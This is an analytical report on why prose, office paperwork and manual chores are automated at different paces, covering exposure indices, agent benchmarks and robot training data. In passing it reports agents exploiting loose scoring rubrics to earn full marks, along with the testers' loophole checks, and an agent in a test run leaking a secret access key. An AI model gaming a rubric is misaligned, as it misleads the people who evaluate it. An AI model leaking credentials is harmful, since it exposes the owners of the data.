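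The two indices also rank some jobs outside the office very differently. Power plant operators, air traffic controllers and railroad conductors have low exposure to language models but score high for practice, because instruments immediately show the results of their decisions. Such jobs, with low β and high RL scores, made up 3.3% of the American positions in the sample and are a good test of the two explanations. If AI takes over monitoring a power plant before it takes over comparable tasks for which more text exists, found text was not the deciding factor.

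### An index that scores data directly

Of all these indices, only Schaal's gives data a large role. It scores each O\*NET task from 0 to 2 on four factors, where 2 always means easier to automate. PV is how much performance varies between trained workers, TK is how little tacit knowledge the task needs, DA is data abundance, and AG is how little advantage the human brain has over a neural network. A task's score is

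E = 0.25 × (PV + TK + DA + AG)

and core tasks count double in an occupation's average. Three language models did the scoring, and Schaal averaged their answers.

The instructions for data abundance tell the models to consider whether examples of people doing the task exist online, in databases or in digital archives. Debugging software gets a 2 because programmers have posted billions of examples. Working with software architects to understand what a business needs gets a 1. Adjusting industrial machinery "by feel and sound" gets a 0, because little about it exists in digital form beyond basic manuals.

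Online merchants, logistics analysts and graphic designers ranked among the most automatable occupations, and riggers and power-line installers among the least. The overall index correlates at 0.72 with Eloundou's, even though the instructions were completely different. Schaal takes this as evidence that having language models score tasks is a robust method.

Schaal also compared each factor with nine older measures of exposure and routine work. Data abundance was higher in occupations with a higher β, even after adjusting for the other eight measures, which directly links data to exposure. But the brain-advantage factor, which depends partly on whether a task is physical, was more strongly linked to β and so better matches what language models can do.

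It is also unclear what the data scores measure. The instructions count tutorials and descriptions as well as examples, so a task such as cooking can score highly just because people write about it a lot. Private records are a bigger problem, because the instructions first mention databases and archives, but the scoring levels refer mostly to what exists online. A language model could reasonably give reconciling invoices a 2, because companies hold so many invoices, or a 0, because almost none are public. The index therefore can't settle whether the data explanation holds for office paperwork, which is one of its most important cases.

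Averaging is also a problem here, because a task with no recorded examples can still score 1.5 out of 2 if it gets the top score on everything else. The formula therefore assumes that automation doesn't require data. That assumption may be correct, but the index can't be used to test it.

Schaal hopes the index will outlast those tied to current models, because it describes what makes a task automatable in principle. This is least convincing for data abundance, since a company that recorded ten thousand hours of people adjusting machinery would change that task's score even though the work itself stayed the same.

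### When language models do the scoring

Language models scored the tasks in all three recent indices, although Eloundou and colleagues also used people. Models can score 18,000 tasks quickly and cheaply, but it isn't clear that their scores are accurate.

In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, apply Eloundou's rubric to the same tasks. Average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 depending on the model, and agreement on individual labels was as low as 57%. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, one model rated 3% of occupations as high risk and another rated 51% that way. Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini ranked them much lower.

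Such differences can change a study's conclusions. When Yin and colleagues analyzed employment by county, exposure had a statistically significant negative effect with one model's scores and an insignificant positive effect with another's. Payroll studies that sort occupations by exposure could have the same problem.

People and models also disagree. GPT-4 gave medical transcriptionists a β of 0.87, while human raters gave them 0.23. Machines now transcribe recorded speech well, so GPT-4 was probably closer in this case, but nobody has checked thousands of other tasks this way.

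Other research finds more agreement. In *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), which covers 750 million Chinese job advertisements, fourteen models scored tasks. A single model's reliability, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.81 for exposure to language models and 0.92 for how much manual skill a task needs, but only 0.57 for how well AI complements the person doing it. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between two Anthropic models that scored the same 114 tasks, but only 0.31 to 0.41 between those models and an OpenAI model. Models from the same company may agree partly because they share training data and methods, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that their scores are accurate.

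Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated their scoring with GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, and the occupation scores had correlations of about 0.97. Much of that agreement comes from the physical gate. By the averages they report, the difference between tasks that fail the gate and tasks that pass it accounts for about 80% of the variation in task scores. Models that classify the same tasks as physical will therefore have similar scores overall, even if their scores for office work differ. The correlation with β is better evidence, because it fell sharply under all three models when physical tasks were removed, to between 0.38 and 0.43. The finding that practice and language-model exposure favour different desk work therefore doesn't depend on Gemini.

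These results suggest that models can reliably tell physical work from desk work but are less reliable about work that requires judgement. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Exposure Scores* that the disagreements Yin and colleagues found were largest for supervisors and for jobs that mix thinking with physical tasks. The data explanation contrasts prose with paperwork, which are both desk work, so it needs good scores in the area where models disagree more.

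Having a language model score data abundance is riskier still, because it can't look up how many examples of a task it was trained on. It has to estimate this from the task description, and may score data as abundant just because AI does the task well. The scores would then correlate with exposure even if the actual amount of data didn't. Job titles can also skew a model's ratings. Schaal found that Gemini 2.5 Flash rated technicians of every kind, from pharmacy to forestry, as much more exposed than the other two models did, apparently because of the word "technician".

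In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin argues for reporting a range of estimates instead of a single score. Steele and Cruz average five indices, which is sensible for someone choosing a career. But averaging doesn't help explain the order of automation, because it hides the assumptions that need testing.

### What a direct test would need

A direct test would need to count each task's recorded examples without asking a language model to guess. Researchers could search public collections such as Common Crawl and GitHub, counting finished products separately from records of how they were made. Private records would be harder to count. Researchers could survey firms about what they keep, but only the AI companies know which of these records they have bought.

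It would also need a measure of what AI can do that doesn't come from ratings. The Remote Labor Index is the right kind of measure because it judges finished work, but its projects cover too few kinds of work. With a similar test for several hundred tasks, researchers could estimate

ability = a + b × log(examples) + c × verifiability + d × digital + error

where "digital" records whether the whole task happens on a computer. The logarithm reflects the diminishing returns to data in language-model training. If b stayed clearly above zero after adjusting for the other factors, tasks with more examples would tend to come first even among equally checkable desk work. If it fell to zero, data would probably have been getting credit for those other advantages. The researchers would have to count the examples from before AI became good at the task, since people also publish a great deal of AI-made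 work afterward.

A count of a task's own records would still understate the useful data if a model also learns from records of other work. Developers could avoid this problem by training two otherwise identical models, leaving one kind of record out of the second, and comparing the two on the task. This would be expensive at full scale, but smaller models might be enough to show which tasks depend most on their own records.

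It is easier to compare how models perform the same task in different languages. Writing a business letter is much the same task in English and in Icelandic, and equally hard to check, but far more English text exists. Lund and colleagues note that language models perform worse in some languages than in others, which is what we would expect if data matters. Because this comparison holds the task constant, it can show how much additional data improves a model's letters, but not whether a shortage of data also explains why AI automated invoices later than poems.

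## Why has office paperwork been harder to hand off than prose?

Office paperwork has been harder to hand off than prose partly because computers took over the easy parts decades ago. The work left to people is mostly exceptions, coordination and tasks that cross several systems, and very little of it leaves a public record. AI agents improved at this work quickly during 2026, but they still fail too often for companies to let them do it unsupervised.

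### The paperwork that software left

Most of the calculation and filing once done in offices was routine in Autor, Levy and Murnane's sense, meaning that someone could write down the rules. Companies began moving it to computers in the 1950s. A payroll program now works out the tax for ten thousand people, and a clerk handles the exceptions, such as an employee whose overtime was charged to the wrong project.

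Before language models, software had automated much of the easy paperwork but little prose. It could check spelling and fill in form letters, but people wrote nearly everything else. When language models arrived, people were therefore still writing the easy pieces, such as standard product descriptions. AI would look much better at paperwork if we tested it on everything clerks did in 1950.

Software also created new paperwork, because someone has to carry information between programs that don't share it. Zapier, a company that sells connections between programs, offers ready-made connections for more than 9,000 apps. According to Zapier's *Introducing AutomationBench*, businesses have built another 140,000 private connections for their own internal systems, which few outsiders see. Shepard and Salimans (2026) note in *AutomationBench* that a single task may involve a customer database, an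 inbox, a calendar and a messaging app. An agent has to work out how to access each one, follow a policy document and enter the correct data everywhere.

### A disputed expense claim

An expense claim is the lead example in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which describes a test of AI agents that operate computers. An employee wants the company to pay for a trip, but the evidence is scattered and inconsistent. The first five steps below follow that example. The last two add a hypothetical dispute with the finance department over the hotel bill.

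| Step | What it needs | Why there is no public record |
|---|---|---|
| Read the claims guide | Account codes and rules on receipts | It is an internal document |
| Find the right amount | Receipts, e-tickets and bank charges | They are private and show personal details |
| Fill in an old claims portal | Employee details that appear only in an earlier claim | The portal is behind a login, and nobody logs the clicks |
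| React to a new email that changes the claim | A second look at the inbox | The finished claim doesn't show that anything changed |
| Resolve evidence that doesn't match | The employee's explanation | People often give it in conversation |
| Decide whether to waive the hotel limit | How the company treated similar cases | The rule is a habit that nobody wrote down |
| Approve and pay | Authority to spend the money | Permissions exist only as settings in the company's software |

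Companies rarely publish complete workflows like this one because they involve sensitive data, proprietary tools or specialised conventions. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, the public material is mostly introductory tutorials and discussions of isolated problems.

However, some items in the table are local facts that an agent can't learn from other firms' data. Even after training on a million of their claims, it wouldn't know this employee's ID number or this company's hotel limit. Like a newly hired clerk, it would need access to the right files. Training can give it the habits of looking in the earlier claim for the ID, checking the inbox again before submitting, and asking the employee when two receipts don't match. The idea that data sets the pace applies to these habits, but not to the local facts, which the agent can get only if the company gives it access.

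Companies have reasons to hesitate before handing paperwork to AI agents. In one OSWorld 2.0 run, an agent uploaded a software project but also leaked a secret access key that was in one of the files.

Adapting AI to each company also costs money. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* gives the example of a bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year. Checking food quality makes up about 6% of their work, so a camera system that did it would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. Measured by wages, only 23% of the work that computer vision could do was worth paying to automate. That estimate is based on 2022 wages and vision systems that needed customising for each use. A language-model agent can read a new company's guide, so adapting it is probably cheaper, but someone still has to connect it to the claims portal and decide what it may approve.

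### How errors add up

Suppose an agent does each of twenty steps correctly 98% of the time, and one mistake spoils the claim. The chance that it gets the whole claim right is

0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

or about two in three. At 95% per step the chance falls to 36%. To get 95% of claims right, the agent would need to be about 99.7% reliable at every step.

An early mistake does more damage in office paperwork than in prose. A wrong amount in the second step of an expense claim carries through to the payment, while a dull sentence in an article doesn't make later paragraphs wrong, and an editor can fix it in seconds.

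This arithmetic gives too low a success rate, though, because it assumes that steps fail independently and that the agent never notices a mistake. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the tasks in the older version of OSWorld, which typically take a person about two minutes. The median task in OSWorld 2.0 takes about 1.6 hours, or 48 times as long. If mistakes came at a constant rate, the model would complete 0.835^48 of the longer tasks, or about 0.02%, but it completed 20.6%. Some long tasks are probably easy throughout, and agents do catch some of their errors, although they spent less than 7% of their effort correcting them.

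Models still complete a much smaller share of long tasks than of short ones. On tasks that should take a person less than 45 minutes, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20 and 24%. No model in that analysis completed more than 10% of tasks of around two and a half hours, and none completed any of the longest tasks.

The same agents scored much higher when partial progress counted. OSWorld 2.0 divides each task into an average of about 27 checkpoints, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% when it got credit for the ones it passed. Someone can improve a half-finished article, but nobody gets reimbursed for a half-finished expense claim, and the clerk who takes it over first has to find out which parts are correct.

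### Where the checks go

Whether a company hands over a series of steps to AI depends on how often a person has to check them. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models this choice. A person can do a step by hand, have AI do it and check the result, or let AI pass its result straight to the next step. A chain is a run of AI steps with one human check at the end. Adding a step to a chain requires no extra check, but makes the whole chain more likely to fail.

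A simplified version shows how much this matters. Suppose a job has twenty steps, each check takes five minutes, the AI's own time costs nothing, and a chain that fails its check starts again. If the AI gets each step right with probability p, a chain of k steps succeeds with probability p^k and needs 1/p^k attempts on average. The twenty steps then take

(20/k) × 5/p^k minutes of checking.

| Reliability per step | Check every step | Check only at the end | Best plan |
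|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 125 minutes | 434 minutes | 61 minutes, checking every four or five steps |
| 90% | 111 minutes | 41 minutes | 29 minutes, checking every ten |
| 98% | 102 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes, checking once |

A company that checks every step of an AI's work gains little when the AI becomes more reliable at each step. The large savings come when the AI is good enough for the company to remove checks. Demirer and colleagues conclude that improvements in AI may have little effect on how a firm works until the AI crosses a threshold, and that the firm then reorganises abruptly. Slow progress in automating offices is therefore weak evidence that progress will stay slow.

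The last row also shows that an agent that fails a third of the time can save a lot of work if its output is easy to check and its failures do no harm. Product descriptions meet both conditions, since a shopkeeper can read one in a minute and ask for another. Expense claims often meet neither, because checking one properly means opening the receipts and bank records again, which is much of the original work. Recovering money paid by mistake is also harder than generating another paragraph.

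Steps that need a person also break the chain. In the disputed claim, the employee has to explain the mismatch and a manager has to approve the hotel bill, so AI can't process the whole claim alone, no matter how reliable it is. Demirer and colleagues make the same point about teaching. A lecturer prepares research, slides and examples before the lecture, so AI could do this work in one chain. A tutor does similar work in small pieces between exchanges with the student, so delegating it is less useful.

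They tested the model by combining O\*NET tasks, Eloundou's exposure scores and records of what people used Claude for. The steps that AI carried out did tend to come in consecutive blocks. Among occupations with the same share of exposed steps, those whose exposed steps were more scattered used AI for fewer of them. When similar steps appeared in different occupations, AI was more likely to do them where it also did the neighbouring steps. O\*NET doesn't give the order of the steps in each occupation, so a GPT model guessed it, and any errors may have distorted all three results. Even so, the second result helps explain why paperwork can score high on exposure while people still do it.

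### Making the missing records

AI companies are now producing the records that offices never published. One method is to let a model practise in an imitation office. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink report that start-ups sell virtual workplaces with an email inbox, a Slack messaging account, a web browser and coding tools. The researchers' index of how easily AI could practise a job's tasks ranks clerical jobs highest.

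OSWorld 2.0 is a test, not a training product, but it shows what a simulated office requires. It has 31 purpose-built websites, including imitations of email, banking and team chat. Each task comes with files, messages and past records whose names, dates and amounts agree. New emails can arrive while the agent is working. A second AI model plays the employee and answers questions using only what that employee would know.

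Finding realistic work to put in the office was harder. Interviews with professionals produced good tasks but cost too much to do on a large scale. Questionnaires were quick, but people misjudged how complex a task should be and rarely supplied the missing details afterwards. Tasks written by a language model had unrealistic documents and combined unrelated operations. A small group of trained annotators eventually produced about 90% of the tasks, after learning the work from YouTube tutorials, software manuals, Reddit discussions and their own jobs. The office was therefore partly reconstructed from the same public material that leaves out unwritten rules.

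Each task also needs a scoring rubric, and an agent may exploit a careless one. If the task is to find the shortest walking route but the rubric checks only the stops, a driving route earns full marks. Two people therefore completed every task to check the instructions and scoring, and several AI agents then attempted it to expose loopholes. This work produced 108 tasks. Agents' Last Exam, a larger test, has more than 1,000 tasks from experts in 55 professional fields, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026).

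Recording people as they work avoids having to reconstruct how they did it. In April 2026, Meta told its American employees that it was installing software to capture their mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional pictures of their screens, according to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). A memo said that Meta's models struggled with things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and that staff could help "simply by doing their daily work". Meta said it would not use the recordings to judge performance. It also planned to lay off 10% of its workforce, starting on 20 May.

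Staff could not opt out at first, and more than 1,800 signed a petition to scrap the programme. Some feared that it would capture passwords and immigration documents, or train their replacements. In June, Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. An engineer then discovered that people across the company could see the collected data, including private conversations (Business Standard, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*, 2026). Meta paused the programme on 22 June (Washenko, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, 2026). The programme was still suspended two months later, and Meta has not said whether it trained any model on the recordings.

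The programme therefore can't show whether such data works, and it may have collected data that agents didn't most need. *OSWorld 2.0* found that agents already handled menus and buttons well. They failed when they had to work out something the instructions didn't state, keep track of many items, reconcile conflicting records or notice that the situation had changed. A log of clicks shows that a clerk approved a claim, but not that the clerk remembered a similar one from last year. Another Meta plan looks more promising. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, told staff that agents should do most of the work and learn from the places where people "felt the need to intervene". Data from those interventions would cover the exceptions, which make up most of the work that software doesn't already do.

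### Office agents in late 2026

Scores on office tasks rose sharply in the second half of the year:

| Test | Typical task | Best score, first half of 2026 | Best score, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | A few minutes in one or two programs | 83.5% | 90.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0, full completion | About 1.6 hours, usually across several programs | 20.6% | 28.3%, or 41.7% on a modified version |
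| AutomationBench | A business process across several apps | 9.9% | 56.3% |

Agents can now do most short computer tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), updated in August, lists a score of 90.2%. On Steel's leaderboard for OSWorld 2.0, Simular's agent Sai completed 28.3% of the tasks in full, and Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7%. Anthropic had changed some of the tasks and the grading for the Claude result, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

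Higher figures for OSWorld 2.0 usually include partial credit for unfinished tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for instance, reports 72.6% for that model, but this score includes partial credit and covers only the tasks that work without internet access. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* counts a task only if the agent passed every checkpoint, which better indicates whether a company could hand the work over.

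AutomationBench shows the fastest progress. It puts agents in simulated companies with 47 business tools and checks whether the records are correct at the end. On 21 April the best model scored 9.9%, according to Mostly Serious' *MSAI Benchmark Brief*. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% in September, and the top score on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* has since reached 56.3%. Agents in this test use programming interfaces rather than clicking, which is another reason to doubt that recordings of mouse movements are what they lack most.

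Training aimed at office work may explain some of this rise. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's professional skills partly to "targeted training for professional environments". The model's AutomationBench score was more than double the 18.1% of OpenAI's previous model, while its score on one broad index of AI ability hardly changed, from 60.9 to 61.2. We would expect a general improvement in ability to have raised the index more. But GPT-6 Astra also made large gains in mathematics and on a test of scientific work done at a computer terminal, and OpenAI hasn't published what it trained the model on, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

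Costs have fallen as well. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt at an OSWorld 2.0 task. It completed about one task in five, so each completed task cost about $350, more than many companies would pay a person for 1.6 hours of work. Sai costs $15.70 per attempt, or about $56 per completed task. The leading model on AutomationBench costs $1.69 per attempt, or about $3 per completed task. None of these figures includes the cost of finding out which attempts failed.

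Office paperwork still lags behind prose, but the gap is shrinking quickly. An agent that gets 56% of business processes right leaves the rest wrong or unfinished, often in a database that other people rely on. In November, Epoch AI found that no model could do Epoch's own recurring work to the standard it expects of an employee. Models do better on Agents' Last Exam, where GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3%. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 5.2 points more at less than a third of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). But that test is less about office systems, and only about a third of its public tasks mainly use software with a graphical interface.

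No test of prose is as strict as the ones behind these results. AutomationBench fails an agent for one wrong entry, whereas a client may accept a product description with a clumsy sentence. Some of the gap therefore reflects how exact the work has to be, and would remain even if companies published every expense claim they had processed. It is also hard to tell which missing skill causes agents to fail. *OfficePrism* (2026) points out that a single score can combine navigating software, coordinating a project and knowing how a department works, and proposes 420 tasks that each stay within one business function. If agents do well on those but still fail when a claim passes from sales to finance, more examples of ordinary bookkeeping won't help much. They would need records of the handover, which are among the records companies are least likely to have kept.

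## Why are household chores and manual work late?

Household chores and much manual work are late to be automated partly because almost nobody had recorded the movements they require. In 2026 companies began filming people's hands at work on a large scale, and robots trained on more of this footage generally do better, so the lack of data was an obstacle. But robots also lack a good sense of touch, and they have to work reliably in homes where people move the furniture and dishes can break.

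### What a robot has to learn from

A language model can do its work by predicting text, but a robot has to move, so it needs training examples that pair camera images with the motor movements that followed. One common design is the vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction, such as "put the plates on the rack", and predicts a short run of movements. The robot carries these out, its cameras take new images, and the model predicts the next run.

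To do manual work, a model has to predict many movements. The main robot in *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) has two arms that can each move in 7 ways and two hands that can each move in 22, which makes 58 separate movements to coordinate.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates the size of the shortage in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025). He calculates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train large vision-language models. The text part is easy to check. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which would take someone reading 240 words a minute nonstop about 90,000 years.

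The largest dataset recorded by people steering robots held about one year of data. Many robots and operators collected it in under a year, and at that rate a robot dataset to match ChatGPT's would take 100,000 years to collect. That assumes nobody hires more operators, and Goldberg doesn't expect it to take that long. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg predicted only that humanoid robots wouldn't be working as surgeons or butlers within ten years.

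Reading time is also an odd unit for comparing text with movement. Robots may need less than 100,000 years of data because many new systems start from a model already trained on web data, so they can recognize a plate before they learn to pick one up. They may instead need more, as Goldberg believes, because movement is more complicated than text. The estimate still gives a sense of scale. In 2025 robot data was scarcer than text by a factor of tens of thousands, so a few more warehouses full of operators could not have closed the gap.

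### Where robot data comes from

| Source | What it records | Main weakness | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Images and motor positions | An hour of work gives an hour of data | About 1 year in the largest dataset of 2025 |
| Simulation | Images and motor commands | Contact, friction and cloth behave wrongly | As much as computers can run |
| Internet video | Flat images | No forces or exact motion | About 35,000 years on YouTube |
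| First-person video | A close view of the hands | No forces or motor commands | Over 114 years, filmed for one company in a month |
| Robots already at work | Images and motor commands | Covers only jobs that robots can already do | 22 years at Ambi Robotics |

In teleoperation, a person steers a robot remotely while a computer records the camera images and the position of every motor. This produces the right kind of data, but only in real time, and the person often has to fold the same towel over and over. Developers have collected more data since Goldberg wrote. *HumanScale* (2026) compares its own models with one trained on 20,000 hours of robot data, or about 2.3 years of continuous recording.

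Simulated robots can practise thousands of times faster than real ones, according to Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World*. Training in simulation works well for walking, flying and backflips, but badly for hands, because an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, from the newsletter topicqueue, describes a comparison of three physics simulators with measurements of real objects. None was consistently accurate, and the largest errors came in sudden contact, fast-moving cloth and soft objects that change shape, which are all involved in washing up and laundry.

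YouTube has plenty of videos of people cooking and folding clothes. But a video is flat, so software has to guess how far away each finger is, and the guesses are too rough for a robot that needs precise movements. The video also doesn't show how hard anyone is squeezing.

First-person video solves part of this. A camera on the head, chest or wrist shows the hands close up, and using two cameras helps to estimate depth. Software then estimates where each joint of the hand is and converts the result into positions for a robot's hand. But the video doesn't record grip force, and the hand often hides the object it is holding. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that some developers ask for wrist cameras because a head camera may miss the moment when a hand touches something.

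Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots that are already useful enough to use commercially. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, makes machines that sort packages. They drop a package a few times an hour, and a person helps out. Over four years they sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data, which Ambi used to improve them and to teach them to stack packages. Goldberg calls this a "data flywheel", in which working robots produce data that makes them capable of more work. A flywheel is hard to start in a kitchen because no robot is yet good enough to be worth using there.

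### Why cars came before dishwashing robots

Waymo's robot taxis also improve with use, because every trip adds to their data. They carry passengers in several American cities, and remote operators guide them through unfamiliar situations.

Driving seems short of data compared with programming, as in the World Economic Forum's article, but it seems to have plenty compared with washing up. A car can record its cameras, steering and brakes together as a by-product of an ordinary trip, whereas washing a pan produces no such record. As the data explanation predicts, self-driving cars were in commercial use before robots could clear a table.

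However, a car has to avoid contact with objects, while most chores require it. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a task-by-task review for Epoch AI, found the same division elsewhere. Robots already deliver food, carry goods around warehouses and inspect remote infrastructure, but most tasks that involve handling objects remain in the laboratory. Moving around without contact may be easier to learn. As far as Goldberg has been told, Waymo also combines learning with conventional engineering, so data alone doesn't explain its success.

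### Who films the chores

Dalvi observed in 2025 that nobody seemed to post first-person footage of washing up. People now film it for money. Memories.ai, a San Francisco start-up, told Shao that its network recorded more than a million hours in the first month of testing its platform, and that it aims for more than 10 million by March 2027. A million hours is about 114 years of continuous video, and recording that much in a month would take about 11,500 people filming for 20 hours a week each.

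On paper, one company recorded more than a hundred times as much data in a month as the largest robot dataset of 2025 contained. That is only about 0.1% of Goldberg's 100,000 years, and at a million hours a month, recording the rest would take 73 years. Ten million hours would be about 1%.

Much of the footage may also be unusable. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) started with about 18,000 hours of raw first-person video and kept roughly 1,850 after removing clips with poor image quality or unreliable hand tracking. If Memories.ai kept the same proportion, about 12 of its 114 years of footage would remain. The footage also contains none of the motor commands that Goldberg was counting.

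Many of the people filming are in India, where men and women record their housework for AI developers, according to *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India* (Hadid, 2026). They earn about 250 rupees ($2.60) an hour, according to *Работникам в Индии платят $2,6 в час за обучение ИИ-роботов*, published by the Russian gaming site PlayGround.ru. The figure is uncertain given its source, but at that rate the wages for a million hours would be only $2.6 million. Chinese robotics companies are also recruiting large numbers of people, according to *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings* (Zhou, 2026). *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores* (Komando, 2026) describes a staffing app in the United States, best known for supplying line cooks, that pays people to wear a camera while they do chores.

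Robot makers are also collecting their own data. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, pays people to record everyday tasks and has arranged with the property company Brookfield to collect video from 100,000 homes, according to Sacra's *$5T/year human-shaped Roomba*. Another robotics company, Sunday, has supplied over 500 households with more than 1,000 gloves that capture hand movements.

### Does more footage make better robots?

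In most experiments published in 2026, researchers found that machines got better at manual work when trained on records that companies had newly created, and some of the improvement was predictable. These experiments come close to testing whether a lack of data explains the delay, because the records hadn't existed before.

Zheng and colleagues, most of them at the chipmaker Nvidia, trained versions of one model on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of first-person video. They then gave each version the same small set of robot demonstrations for five tasks: rolling up a T-shirt, sorting cards, moving fruit with tongs, unscrewing a bottle cap and transferring liquid with a syringe. The average score, which includes credit for partial completion, rose from 0.30 with the least video to 0.71 with the most.

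They also measured how well each version predicted hand movements in human videos it had not seen. The error followed a simple formula:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

Here L is the average squared error, and D is the amount of video. The paper gives D in hours, but the error would then be negative above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible. D is presumably in thousands of hours. On that reading, the error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000.

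Each doubling of the video lowers the error by about 0.002, so each equal improvement takes twice as much video as the last. That is a form of diminishing returns, although Zheng and colleagues found no evidence of them. Progress has to slow before about 3 million hours of video, where the formula would put the error at zero. Memories.ai hopes to have more than three times that much video by next spring.

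The largest test so far comes from the start-up Dyna Robotics, which trained its DYNA-2 model on more than a million hours of human video and no robot data. According to topicqueue, versions trained on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours scored 20%, 28%, 45% and 53% on 14 tasks, after some further training on robots. The average gain was 11 points for each tenfold increase, so 10 million hours might bring the score to about 64%. Scores on individual tasks can rise much less steadily. Turning a key in a lockbox stayed at 0% up to 100,000 hours and jumped to 90% at a million. Dyna chose and scored these tests itself and hasn't released the model, so nobody outside the company can repeat them yet.

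Two other experiments held the amount of robot data fixed, so it is clearer that the human video caused the improvement. In *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026), success on four real tasks rose with each increase in human video, from none to 7,831 hours, although each version had only 20 attempts per task. Yuan and colleagues varied the human video from 1% to 100% of their collection. Using all of it reduced the error in predicting where a real robot's wrist should move by about a fifth. Predictions of finger positions and wrist rotation did not consistently improve, and chores depend heavily on the fingers.

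Success in a simulated kitchen rose only from 38.3% to 43.8% for one kind of model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for the other. With 240 attempts per version, either gain could be due to chance. The weak result for fingers may not be final, because Yuan and colleagues had less than a tenth as much video as Zheng and colleagues and described hands by fingertip positions. Zheng and colleagues found a similar description less dependable than one based on the joints.

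Adding a small amount of human video to the training data can make a robot model perform worse. *UniWAM* (2026) trained models on robot data alone and on robot data with an equal amount of human video. The human video worsened performance on unfamiliar tasks when there was less than about 1,000 hours of it, and improved performance above that amount. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) treats the diversity of the footage as a separate source of improvement, which helps explain why Memories.ai's customers want footage of coffee being made in many different kitchens.

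*HumanScale* found that human video can work better than the same number of hours of robot data, and attributes the steady gains from human video to diversity. This weakens Goldberg's premise that robots need images paired with motor commands for most of their training, though they still seem to need some of this paired data. Zheng and colleagues used four hours of robot data, alongside 50 hours of matching human recordings, to connect what the model had learned from people to a robot's body. With that step, the robot folded shirts with 88% success after one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. Models trained without this step, or without the large collection of human video, failed.

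### What home robots can do unaided

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain judged that folding laundry and tidying were the household tasks closest to real use. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence could do both in unfamiliar homes and with unfamiliar objects. Robots were unreliable at parts of cleaning a kitchen and watering plants. They could grill meat or make a sandwich, but no robot had cooked a complete pasta dish. Nobody had shown a robot closing a full trash bag and taking it out.

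Laundry is ahead even though cloth is one of the things simulators get most wrong. One reason could be that companies have recorded so much folding. Another could be that folding tolerates mistakes. Zheng and colleagues gave their robot only 20 demonstrations of rolling a T-shirt, compared with 100 for each of the other tasks, because rolling a shirt needs less precise control. A robot that drops a shirt can also pick it up and try again, whereas a dropped wine glass is likely to break.

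The best-known robot for sale to households is NEO, from the company 1X. It costs $20,000, stands five feet six inches tall, moves slowly and runs for four hours on a charge, according to *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026). In *NEO*, 1X promises "basic autonomy" on delivery. It gives answering the door as its example of something the robot does by itself, and laundry as its example of a complex task, for which a 1X employee can supervise the robot remotely at a scheduled time.

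Notebookcheck points out that 1X has not specified which functions will work without help. In October, Computerra's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reported that an operator in a virtual-reality headset still controlled NEO. A buyer at the end of 2026 should therefore expect a remote operator to do some of the housework and to see inside the home while doing it. Those sessions can also give 1X teleoperation data from real homes. Sacra thinks the first home robots serve more to start collecting this kind of data than to sell in volume.

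Press coverage often cites a much gloomier figure. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* takes its number from Stanford's AI Index, which relies on a contest built on the BEHAVIOR-1K simulated homes. Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard* shows that the winning team fully completed 12.4% of the attempts in the hidden test. But the contest used simulated robots in 2025, so it is a poor measure of what real ones do now. The 12.4% is also an improvement, since the first learning algorithms tried on BEHAVIOR-1K completed no tasks without a great deal of built-in help.

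Single-purpose machines have done much better. Robots that clean floors and mow lawns are already a $10 billion market, according to Rivière and Denain, even though each does only one job on fairly flat ground.

### What more data may not fix

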